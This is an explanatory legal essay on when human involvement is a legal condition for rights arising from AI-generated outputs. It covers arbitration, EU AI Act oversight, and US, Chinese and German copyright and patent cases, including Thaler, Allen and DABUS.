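# Human validation as a condition of legal rights in AI-generated outcomes

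## How an AI-generated outcome becomes a legal right

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that a person must take part before an AI system's output takes effect. Such rules exist in copyright, patent law, public administration and arbitration. Depending on the rule, the person may have to create the work, make the decision, check the output, or only be available if somebody complains. The rules also differ in what happens if no person takes part.

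Most AI outputs, such as a suggested recipe, give nobody a right to enforce in court. A right-conferring outcome is an output that, if legally valid, gives someone an enforceable claim against other people or the state. For example, whoever owns the copyright in an illustration can stop others from copying it and can charge them for a licence. If the same picture has no copyright, anyone may copy it. Similarly, a patent on a new battery material lets its holder stop competitors from making or selling it, usually for twenty years from the application.

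The other two examples are decisions. When an agency grants a housing benefit, the claimant gains a right to be paid. A tax assessment gives the state a claim against the taxpayer. An arbitral award is a ruling by a private adjudicator whom both sides have agreed to obey. The winner can ask a court to enforce it against the loser's assets, in most countries under the 1958 New York Convention.

In all of these, the output is separate from the legal right, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* shows. This service handles construction disputes argued on documents alone. The parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues, takes comments from a human arbitrator and drafts an award. The parties never see this draft, and it binds nobody. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it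 if necessary and issues it. Once issued, the award can require one side to pay the other, even if the arbitrator changed nothing in the draft. Both sides must opt in, and the law firm Gowling WLG notes that the service takes only arbitrations begun after 3 November 2025.

### Four legal roles for the person

The strictest rule a legislator can adopt is to make a human act a precondition, so that no right arises without it. Copyright and patent law in the United States both work this way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), copyright does not extend to purely AI-generated material. No copyright exists in such an image, even if a company has sold licences to it for years. Under the US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), examiners are to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system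 as an inventor. Leaving the AI off the application does not help if no natural person conceived the invention.

With official decisions and awards the consequence is messier, because a document exists and people have usually acted on it. Lawyers distinguish a void act, which never had any legal effect, from a voidable one, which binds until a court or the authority itself sets it aside. The difference matters in practice: a taxpayer who misses the deadline for contesting a voidable assessment generally has to pay it. Which of the two follows from a missing official depends on the country and the statute, and some statutes have closed off part of the argument in advance. Section 119 of the German Fiscal Code, in its *Second Chapter. Administrative acts*, requires a written tax decision to carry the signature or name of the head of the authority, a deputy or an appointee. It then exempts decisions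 issued on a standard form or with the aid of automated mechanisms. So a German tax notice with no official's name on it is not defective for that reason. (This settles the form of the notice only. Whether an official must have made the decision is a separate matter.)

Courts can also set awards aside. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expects algorithmic reasoning in AI-drafted awards to lead to challenges over whether the tribunal was impartial and properly constituted, even though a human arbitrator validates the draft. If a court sets the award aside, the parties will often have to argue the case again.

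An artist or inventor who wants the right can supply the human part herself, and she bears the loss if she does not, but a benefit claimant depends on the agency to supply the official. A rule that voided every automated decision would protect claimants against wrongful refusals, but it would also take benefits away from people who were entitled to them, because of an omission by the agency that they had no means of knowing about.

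The law can instead leave the outcome alone and put a duty on whoever runs the system. The EU's AI Act mostly does this. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and other articles bind the organisations that use the systems ("deployers"). *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the Polish legal portal In Principle, points out that no provision explicitly requires deployers to keep a high-risk system under human oversight. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The piece infers a duty to oversee from these provisions and the Act's stated aims, which seems the better reading. A deployer in breach risks a fine, and an authority can order a dangerous, non-compliant system off the market. But the Act does not void the system's past outputs,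 so if an unsupervised system refuses someone a benefit, the refusal stands until the claimant contests it under ordinary administrative law.

One provision of the Act seems to make human verification a precondition. Where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Even here, national procedural law would probably determine whether a decision taken without the two checks is invalid.

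Review on request brings in a human even later. The system decides, the decision takes effect, and a person looks at it only if someone affected asks. Online platforms in the EU work this way. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, explains that a platform may remove a post automatically but must involve appropriately qualified staff if the user complains. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, likewise lists human intervention among the safeguards for some solely automated decisions, those made with no meaningful human involvement. If nobody asks for review, the absence of a human has no consequence. If somebody asks and gets another automated answer, the natural remedy is a rehearing by a person, and the original decision may well stand in the meantime. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that review after the fact is enough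 to undo the harm caused by a wrongful removal. That concern is greater for a family whose benefit stops in January and isn't reviewed until June.

In the remaining role, the person supervises the system as a whole and may never see an individual case. *In Principle* gives the example of an AI system that decides employees' pay rises, where the overseer makes sure that the results as a whole keep to a defined level of parity but does not examine individual rises. This is a form of institutional oversight, which relies on prior justification, testing, audit and appeal instead of a check on each outcome. When such oversight is missing, the usual response is to correct, suspend or withdraw the system. The individual decisions remain in force unless someone reopens them, and a fault found in an audit may have affected every decision since the previous one.

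### Contribution and validation

Human "involvement" can mean contribution or validation. Contribution is human input that shapes the output, such as the creative expression in a picture or the conception of an invention. In validation, a person checks and approves an output the AI has already produced.

Suppose an art director types "lighthouse in a storm" into an image generator, checks the forty results one at a time for warped railings and impossible shadows, and approves the only one without a fault. The director validated the picture conscientiously but contributed only the prompt, while the system produced the composition, the colours and the shape of the waves. In the U.S. Copyright Office's analysis, prompts alone do not give a user enough control for copyright with the technology now generally available. Approving a finished picture adds no control over how it looks, however long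 the director spent on it, so there is no copyright in the picture.

Suppose an illustrator draws the lighthouse by hand and has a system colour it, and the file goes to the printer before she has looked at the result. She has not validated the output, but her drawing is still visible in it, and the Office accepts that human authors have copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in the output. She therefore has rights in the coloured picture without having seen it, although they do not extend to whatever the system added.

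American patent law already had a version of this distinction for plants. Under the USPTO guidance, a person who wants a patent on a new plant variety must have contributed to creating the plant, as well as having recognised that it was unique and reproduced it. Finding a remarkable tree is therefore not enough. A chemist who picks the best of an AI system's proposed molecules seems to be in a similar position, although how similar depends on what the chemist had in mind beforehand.

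The rules for decisions and awards emphasize human validation. Under the American Arbitration Association's scheme, the arbitrator does not have to write any of the award, as long as she reviews it and makes the final decision. Evidence about how well people catch a machine's mistakes is therefore directly relevant to these rules, but much less relevant to copyright, where authorship does not depend on how careful the author was.

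### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and regulators tend to describe the human's role in other terms. Three of these come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote. A human in the loop takes part in the process, which cannot finish without that person. A human on the loop monitors a process that runs by itself. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system, but may not follow what it does in each case.

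People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim note that it sometimes refers to people who supervise a model's training and sometimes to people who watch it deal with customers. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person could prevent, change or override it. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but the change reverses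 the effect of human inaction. An official who never responds stops every decision under the approval rule and none under the veto rule.

Under this test, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even if the person signs out of routine, because the test identifies who is necessary but does not establish whether that person examined the output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Lawyers call such formal approval without real examination rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop.

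Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. If an agency's system pays clear claims automatically and sends every proposed refusal to a caseworker, she is in the loop for refusals. For grants she is at most on the loop, and only if she can stop a payment. The EDPS similarly recommends that welfare systems alert an official, and hand over the case if necessary, when, for instance, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Describing such a system as "human in the loop" conveys very little without further detail.

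These terms often correspond to the legal roles, with a precondition meaning a human in the loop and supervision of the whole system meaning a human in command. But the terms describe how a process runs, while the legal roles determine what follows if the person is absent. The two-person biometric check puts humans in the loop through a regulatory duty. An agency may also require a caseworker to approve every payment purely as internal policy. A payment made without approval is then a disciplinary matter, and the claimant's right may be unaffected.

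### The question and the main answers

Legislators can require human involvement in AI-generated outcomes without making human validation a precondition of the resulting rights. They can impose duties on operators, guarantee review on request and have auditors examine the system. A precondition goes further, because the right itself fails if no human has validated the outcome. Legislators therefore need to decide for which outcomes, if any, that consequence is justified.

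One answer, found in copyright and patent law, is that a right exists only if a human author or inventor made the thing. The traditional view of judging and administration is that a person must make the decision, however much a machine did to prepare it. Others would require human review only for some outcomes, such as those with high stakes or those that go against the person concerned. Some hold that rights can arise without human involvement in the individual case, as long as institutions keep the whole system under control.

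## The view that a person must have created the work: copyright

Copyright makes a work more expensive for everyone except its owner. The standard American justification is that fewer people would write, paint or compose without the income from copyright. The US Constitution gives Congress power over copyright for this purpose, to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". An image generator will produce a picture of a lighthouse in a storm whether or not anyone can own it, so a copyright in the picture would make the public pay for something that would have existed anyway.

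### What the incentive argument assumes

This argument for human authorship assumes that copyright exists to get works made. Lawyers for Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who spent years trying to register copyright in a machine-made picture, argued that copyright also exists to get works distributed, which requires investment. Publishers and film studios depend on copyright at least as heavily as authors do, but distributing a work has never been enough to earn a copyright in it. A publisher who reissues a Victorian novel with a new introduction gets a copyright in the introduction but not in the novel, however much the edition cost.

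The argument also assumes that if the machine needs no incentive, nobody else involved needs one either. Companies that build image generators can charge subscriptions and have copyright in their software, but a user who spends weeks revising prompts might not bother if anyone could copy the result. In *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that labour alone earns no copyright. That ruling doesn't show that people will do the work without a reward. The incentive argument is therefore convincing for a picture that took ten seconds but much weaker for one that took a month.

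Finally, the case for denying copyright to machine output requires that owning it would harm the public. One plausible harm is that a person who owned millions of generated pictures could threaten to sue illustrators whose later work happened to resemble one of them. Infringement requires copying, so an illustrator who had never seen the picture would have a defence, but she might need a lawyer to raise it. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, about half of them on whether AI output should qualify. Some argued that protection would benefit the public by leading to more works. Others feared that a flood of AI output would weaken people's incentive to create. This fear doesn't obviously support denying copyright, since pictures without copyright are free and also compete with illustrators' work. The Office concluded that existing law was adequate,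 as did the vast majority of commenters.

Existing law does not follow the incentive argument very closely. A tourist who photographs her lunch gets a copyright, although she would have taken the picture without one. The rules depend on whose expression a work contains, which fits better with the idea that copyright rewards the person the expression came from. One objection is that American law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write. But in that case a person wrote the text and the law assigned the authorship to the employer. A picture that a machine generates by itself has no human creator whose authorship the law could assign to someone else.

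### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler tested this view in 2018 when he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his Creativity Machine had generated. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) reports that he named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The application described the work as "created autonomously by machine", according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it. A district court upheld the refusal, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, did the same in 2025.

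The appeals court reasoned mainly from the text of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at its other provisions on authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a later case, lists the main ones. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. When an author dies, a widow, widower, children or grandchildren can exercise certain rights. An application must give the author's nationality or domicile. A machine has no lifespan, family or nationality, and the court concluded that many of these provisions "make sense only if an author is a human being".

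Thaler's lawyers replied that corporations have counted as authors for more than a century, although a corporation cannot have a surviving spouse either. But the Act has special provisions for corporations and none for machines. Under the Act, an employer "is considered the author" of work its staff produce, and copyright in that work lasts for a fixed term instead of one based on a lifetime. The court's reading of what Congress meant in 1976 seems right, but it does not settle what copyright ought to cover, because a legislature could write the missing provisions, as the British Parliament did for computer-generated works in 1988.

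The court ruled narrowly that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires human authorship. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument, since he had not properly raised it before the Copyright Office. The judges called disagreements over how much AI a human author may use "neither here nor there", because Thaler's form listed a machine as the sole author and so left no human contribution to weigh.

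In October 2025, Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government opposed the request, and the Court refused it on 2 March 2026. The refusal leaves the lower ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The decision will rarely matter to working artists, since few of them want to name a machine as the author. They say they are the authors and the machine was their tool.

### The Copyright Office's test

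In its 2025 report, the Office concluded that using AI as a tool to assist human creativity does not affect copyright, and that each case depends on how far a person controlled the expressive elements of the output. Expressive elements are the particular form an author gives to an idea. Copyright covers that form but never the idea itself, so anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, but not copy another painter's version of it. The Supreme Court has described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

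The U.S. Copyright Office argues that prompts do not make a user the author because they supply an idea and leave the machine to turn it into expression. Its example is a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, while the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compares this to commissioning an artist. American courts have repeatedly refused to treat even fairly demanding clients as authors. In one case, a woman told programmers what tasks their software should perform and how it should sort data. In another, a house builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings.

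An author can still leave the physical work to someone else. In *Andrien*, a man assembled a series of maps and had a printing firm combine them. An appeals court found that he could be the author because he had directed the job in specific detail and the printer only carried it out. The printer had almost no creative decisions left to make, whereas the builder's designer had to make most of the decisions about a house. In principle, then, a prompt could be detailed enough to make its writer the author. The Office's conclusion about prompts covers only the technology generally available in January 2025.

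A user can also add authorship after the machine has finished, by arranging or altering its output. The standard example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. The Office had registered the book before it discovered that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. Kashtanova described trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office cancelled the registration and issued a new one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with that text, but not the pictures themselves. A rival who reprints whole pages therefore infringes, but one who prints a single picture on a T-shirt probably does not. The Office added that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures could also qualify for protection.

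The Ninth Circuit had already made a similar distinction in *Urantia*, a case about a book that both sides believed celestial beings had dictated. The judges said that copyright was not meant for the creations of divine beings, but they upheld the copyright because people had selected and arranged the revelations.

A person can also arrange AI-generated parts within a single image. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey made by having an AI system regenerate one region of the picture after another. The registration rests on how he selected, coordinated and arranged the generated parts.

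In a newer case, a machine altered something a person had made. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI tool redo the picture in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration several times on the ground that the tool had generated the expressive elements. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that he sued in California in May 2026. The refusal is in tension with the rule that an illustrator keeps her rights in a drawing after a machine has coloured it. Under that rule, Sahni probably has a copyright in the photograph and in any parts of it still visible in the new picture, but not in the brushwork.

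### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen has argued harder than anyone that writing prompts can make a person the author of an AI-generated picture. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. By his own account, he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each prompt produced a grid of four candidate pictures. He picked one, used a feature that generates four variations on it, and settled on one result as "acceptable". He then removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the image with other software.

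The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated, but he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused him in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and he sued in September 2024. Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting him, pointed out that the court would be the first federal court to review the Office's test for pictures made with prompts.

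Allen's main precedent is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithography company that copied the photograph argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court found that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and set the light and shade, giving visible form to his own mental conception. Allen contends that he did the same with words. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that his motion lists choices the Office credited to him, including genre, tone, colour, style and how lifelike the picture should be. *Feist* requires only slight creativity, and Allen argues that more than 600 rounds of revision towards a picture he had in mind must exceed that.

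Allen also objects that the Copyright Office is policing artists' methods. Photographers have always benefited from accidents, and he says no court has denied a photographer copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the result. If the Office applied its test consistently, he argues, many registered works would lose their protection.

The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that it had disputed whether the originality was Allen's, not whether the picture was original. Sarony could arrange the draperies himself, whereas Midjourney warned users in its documentation that the system would randomise anything they left out, and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also cited examples from the record. A prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A prompt for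 a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. The Office argued that if the same words lead to such different pictures, the person who wrote them cannot be the one who turned the idea into expression.

Allen treats the 624 prompts as proof of control, but the Office treats them as proof that he lacked it, since he had to keep trying until the system happened to produce something he liked. It found no sign in the record that the first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the last. The Office's argument seems stronger, because the number of attempts does not show who settled the details. On its view, a picture made with very few prompts would have no weaker a claim to copyright. That matters for Tung Tung Sahur, a popular "Italian brainrot" meme character that looks like a cartoon stick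 and took seven prompts to make. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a separate lawsuit is under way over who owns the character, if anyone does.

The part about randomness is less persuasive. Many image generators accept a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, and will normally return the same picture every time they are given the same seed, prompt and settings. The user can then predict the result on the second attempt, but has no more control over where the lamps go. A painter who flings paint at a canvas cannot predict the splashes, yet nobody doubts that she is the author. Allen's difficulty is that Midjourney determined so much of the picture, and he would have the same difficulty if it had done so without any randomness.

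Allen also weakened his case by refusing to give the Office his prompts, saying that disclosing them would be like explaining a magic trick. He supplied only a general description, so nobody could compare his instructions with the resulting image. If a prompt had placed each figure and each light source, the comparison with Sarony would be much closer, but the record contains no evidence of such a prompt.

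The court may not answer the general question. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they defer to an agency's findings of fact, so Judge William Martínez could rule that the Office reasonably found too little control on this record. He could also uphold the refusal solely because Allen would not limit his claim. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration. The parties finished their written arguments in February 2026, and the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as open on 7 July, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

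### *Li v. Liu*

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court accepted an argument much like Allen's. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used it without permission to illustrate an article. The court found that Li was the author and that Liu had infringed his copyright. It ordered her to apologise and pay 500 yuan, roughly $70.

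The court agreed with American courts that an AI system cannot be an author, but disagreed with the Copyright Office about what the user contributes. In its view, Li had designed the woman's appearance by choosing and ordering the prompts, and had shaped the layout and composition through the technical settings. After looking at a first result, he had added prompts and changed settings until he was satisfied. The court thought this process reflected his own aesthetic choices and judgment. It also thought that recognising such pictures as works would encourage people to create with new tools, which is the incentive argument applied to users.

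Both approaches require a human creator, but they apply different tests. The Beijing court asked whether the person had put intellectual effort and personal judgment into the process, and Li clearly had. The Copyright Office asks which features of the finished picture came from the person. Li's evidence was better than Allen's, because the court could follow how his picture changed as he altered the prompts and settings. The Office would probably still have refused him, because he described a young woman's appearance but the machine generated her actual face. The Beijing judgment comes from a first-instance court and does not bind other Chinese courts.

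### Choosing one image out of a hundred

Allen and Li did more than choose, but many users, like the art director with the lighthouses, do little more than type a line and keep the best of, say, a hundred pictures. Choosing well can take taste, and copyright law sometimes protects selection. An anthologist, for example, can hold a copyright in her selection of a hundred poems she didn't write. But her copyright covers only the collection, so it doesn't stop anyone from reprinting a single poem. A user who keeps only one picture has no collection for such a copyright to cover.

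Found objects also suggest that choosing a thing does not make a person its author. A walker who picks one shell out of thousands on a beach may have an excellent eye, but she did not give the shell its shape. Allen concedes in his motion that choosing a shell may not make a person its owner. Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal as a sculpture in 1917. That choice is among the most influential in modern art, but it would be odd to say it made him the author of the urinal's curves. The Seventh Circuit was stricter in *Kelley*. It denied copyright in a wildflower garden to the artist who had planted it, because the garden owed its form to nature.

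The comparison is imperfect because the shell was there before the walker came, whereas the picture would not exist if the user had not asked for it. But a commissioned portrait would not exist without the client's request either, and the painter is still its author.

Selecting a picture does not make someone its author, even in photography, which looks like the best counterexample because photographers routinely take hundreds of frames and publish one. A wedding photographer who takes a thousand pictures and delivers eighty also has copyright in the other 920. Her authorship must therefore come from something she did before choosing, such as deciding where to stand, what to include and when to press the shutter. Similarly, if a user generates a hundred pictures and the ninety-nine rejects have no author, the remaining picture had none either until the user selected it, and selecting it changed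 nothing in the picture.

Allen's lawyers answer this with *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), where a court suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental variation as his own. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that the slip came from the engraver's own hand. On that reading, the case does not let people become authors of someone else's work by approving it.

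A rough calculation suggests how little a choice contributes. Choosing one item from *N* amounts to answering log₂ *N* yes-or-no questions, or about 6.6 for a hundred pictures. Allen's 624 grids of four contained 2,496 pictures, so choosing one is equivalent to answering just over eleven. Even a heavily compressed image file contains hundreds of thousands of binary digits. These figures do not measure creativity, since a haiku also contains little information even though the poet chose every word.

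The calculation assumes a single choice at the end. If each choice steers the next round, the contributions add up. Picking one of four settles two yes-or-no questions, so 600 rounds that each build on the last could settle 1,200. Pigeon breeders work this way, and their choices greatly influence the shape of a fancy pigeon. Someone who repeatedly picks a variation and develops it has a better claim than someone who draws a hundred unrelated pictures and keeps one, although *Kelley* suggests that an American court might still reject it.

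The hardest comparison for the Copyright Office is a photographer who does almost nothing except choose. For example, a driver's dashboard camera records for ten hours, and she picks out the one frame with a meteor in it, which she neither composed nor timed. If she has a copyright in that frame, a person who picked one generated picture can fairly object to being denied one. If she has none, the rule is consistent, but hardly anyone asks photographers to prove what they contributed, whereas the Office questioned Allen closely. He is right about that difference in treatment, but it could justify questioning photographers more closely as well as questioning him less.

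The way courts already treat photographs suggests a possible compromise. In *Harney*, a photographer had photographed a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church, and Sony later restaged the scene for a film. The court found no infringement, because the photographer did not own the pose, the clothes or the church. He would have had a much stronger case if Sony had printed the photograph itself. A legislature could give people who select AI images a similarly narrow right, against exact copies only. It would reward the work of searching without giving anyone control over similar pictures. But it would depart from American copyright law, which has so far required a person to have made the picture, not just found it.

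Under current American law, choosing and approving one image out of a hundred almost certainly does not make a person its author. This may matter less as image generators improve. The Office notes that the *Allen* case does not concern models from early 2025 onwards, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject each picture whole. A user who can have a lamp moved, the sky darkened or a face turned towards the window, without changing anything else, is deciding the details one at a time. After enough such instructions, she is in much the same position as the man who told the printer how to combine his maps.

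## The view that a person must have conceived the invention: patents

In patent law, unlike copyright, a person's claim rests on having had the idea, provided it is specific enough for someone to carry out. A person who tells a machine exactly what to build can therefore be the inventor even if she builds none of it herself. Her claim is harder to establish if the machine also supplied the idea.

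### Conception and reduction to practice

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. The USPTO uses the courts' definition of conception, the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be so clear that a person of ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research, so a goal or a research plan is not enough. Carrying it out is called reduction to practice, which usually means building the device or making the compound and showing that it works. A technician who spends a year building a machine from someone else's complete design has reduced the invention to practice but is not its inventor.

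The leading case on the difference, *Burroughs Wellcome* (1994), concerned the HIV drug AZT. The company's scientists thought of using AZT, an existing compound, against the virus, and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested it for them. A rival manufacturer argued that the government researchers were co-inventors because nobody knew whether the drug would work until they tested it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rejected this argument for five of the six patents because the company's scientists already had a complete idea, and an inventor does not need to know that the idea will succeed.

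Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks an enzyme the malaria parasite needs. The system proposes a structure and a way to make it. She makes the molecule and tests it on infected blood cells, and the parasites die.

When she typed the request, she had a goal but no molecule, so she had conceived nothing. The structure that appeared on her screen was a complete idea, but it had not formed in her mind. She understood it once she had read it, as she would have if a colleague had handed it to her, and in that case the colleague would be the inventor. Making the molecule by the suggested route was reduction to practice, and so was the test if one follows the AZT case. Neither step counts as conception, so she has a working drug that nobody conceived.

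Her claim to inventorship is stronger if the original molecule fails and she has to modify it. If the liver destroys the molecule within minutes, and she works out that replacing one group of atoms will prevent this, she has conceived the modified molecule.

She could also rely on an exception for unpredictable fields such as chemistry and biology. Sometimes a scientist cannot have a definite idea of a compound until she has made it, so conception and reduction to practice happen together. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) extended this exception to AI, accepting that a successful experiment on a system's output can sometimes make the experimenter an inventor. But courts have often used the exception to decide when an inventor had an idea, rather than whose idea it was. If the system specified the molecule and correctly predicted its effect, the experiment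 only confirmed an idea that was already definite. The exception seems more useful to a chemist whose experiment supplied something the output lacked, such as the discovery that a proposed malaria drug also kills a different parasite.

The answer can differ within a single patent. A patent ends in numbered claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from doing. One claim might cover the molecule, which the chemist did not conceive, and another a weekly dose that she worked out herself. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive. It bases this warning on a ruling called *Fortress Iron*, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026).

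### *Thaler v. Vidal*

Stephen Thaler, who tried to register copyright in a picture made by a machine, also tried to patent inventions he attributed to a machine. In July 2019 he filed two US applications, one for a drinks container with fractal walls and one for a device he called Neural Flame. He listed his AI system DABUS as the only inventor on both. The Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) records that he denied contributing to the conception of either invention. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on the system's behalf, along with a document purporting to transfer its rights to himself.

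The judges found this case easy, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". Thaler objected that, under the Act, how an invention is made should not affect whether it can be patented. The judges replied that the provision he cited concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who can be an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, which the judges dismissed as speculative.

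The court took Thaler's account of how DABUS worked as true because the patent office had not disputed it, so the ruling is not evidence that DABUS invented anything by itself. The judges also expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI, the question that matters to almost all other applicants.

### DABUS in other countries

Courts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, as did an appeal board of the European Patent Office. The French news report *L'IA ne peut pas être mentionnée comme inventeur* describes the same outcome in Japan's Supreme Court, and Singh, Sareen and Joshi note in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that Indian law also requires the inventor to be a natural person. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office checks little more than whether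 the paperwork is complete. The UK Supreme Court remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool.

In Germany he did claim this, as a fallback. The Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) deals with four versions of his application. The court rejected DABUS as the inventor, and it rejected an application with no inventor at all. It also rejected a version that named Thaler but added to the description that an AI had created the invention, because the addition cast doubt on whether he was the inventor. It accepted the last version, which named Thaler as the inventor who had "prompted" DABUS to generate the invention. (The word in the original, Bundesgerichtshof (2024), is *veranlasst*, which means "caused" or "induced" and does not imply that he typed a prompt.)

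The German judges required only a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not itself inventive. They listed possible contributions, including owning the system, training it, starting the search, and checking and selecting from its results, but declined to decide which of these is enough. In their view, there will always be some human contribution, because no system then known to science looked for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

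In ruling for Thaler, the court held only that the form was in order and that nobody could verify at the application stage whether he was right to call himself the inventor. It did not find that he had invented the container. Under German law, a person who believes that she is the true inventor can demand the patent for herself. When the invention is a machine's output, there may be nobody to make that demand, so an exaggerated claim to have invented it could go unchallenged. An American patent is more open to challenge, because a company sued for infringement can argue that no human conceived the invention. The experts cited by 商傳媒 expect this defence to become common.

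### The American guidance of 2024 and 2025

The US patent office has tried two approaches to the cases that *Thaler v. Vidal* left open. In February 2024 it adopted the *Pannu* factors (named after a 1998 case), a test that courts use for inventions with several human inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention. The person must also do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

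Applying these factors to one person and a machine means asking whether her contribution would have made her a co-inventor if the machine had been a human colleague. Under the 2024 guidance, someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not qualify as an inventor, and someone who merely owns or oversees the system does not. Someone who writes a prompt to draw out a particular solution might qualify, as might someone who builds or trains a system with a specific problem in mind.

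In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew all of this guidance. It reasoned that the *Pannu* factors are for determining whether people are joint inventors, and that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. When one person works with AI, examiners therefore ask only whether that person conceived the invention. If several people work with AI, the factors still apply among the people. The USPTO now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and accepts that they may "generate ideas" while remaining tools of the human who conceived the invention.

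Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, see a significant policy shift back to human conception alone. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration, since the case law is the same. They expect examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

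As written, the 2025 test looks stricter than the 2024 one. A chemist who designed half of a molecule and left the rest to an AI system could have passed in 2024, because half is a significant contribution. Under the 2025 test she needs a complete idea of the molecule, and it is unclear whether the AI system's half counts as hers. The engineer who trained the system is even less likely to pass, because he cannot have had a mental picture of a molecule he had never seen.

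In practice the new test is probably more lenient. Under both versions, examiners presume that the named inventors are the real ones, but the 2024 guidance also told them to evaluate the evidence carefully and reminded them that they could ask applicants for more. The 2025 guidance contains no such instructions. The USPTO presented the revision as carrying out an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which suggests that it did not intend to reject more applications.

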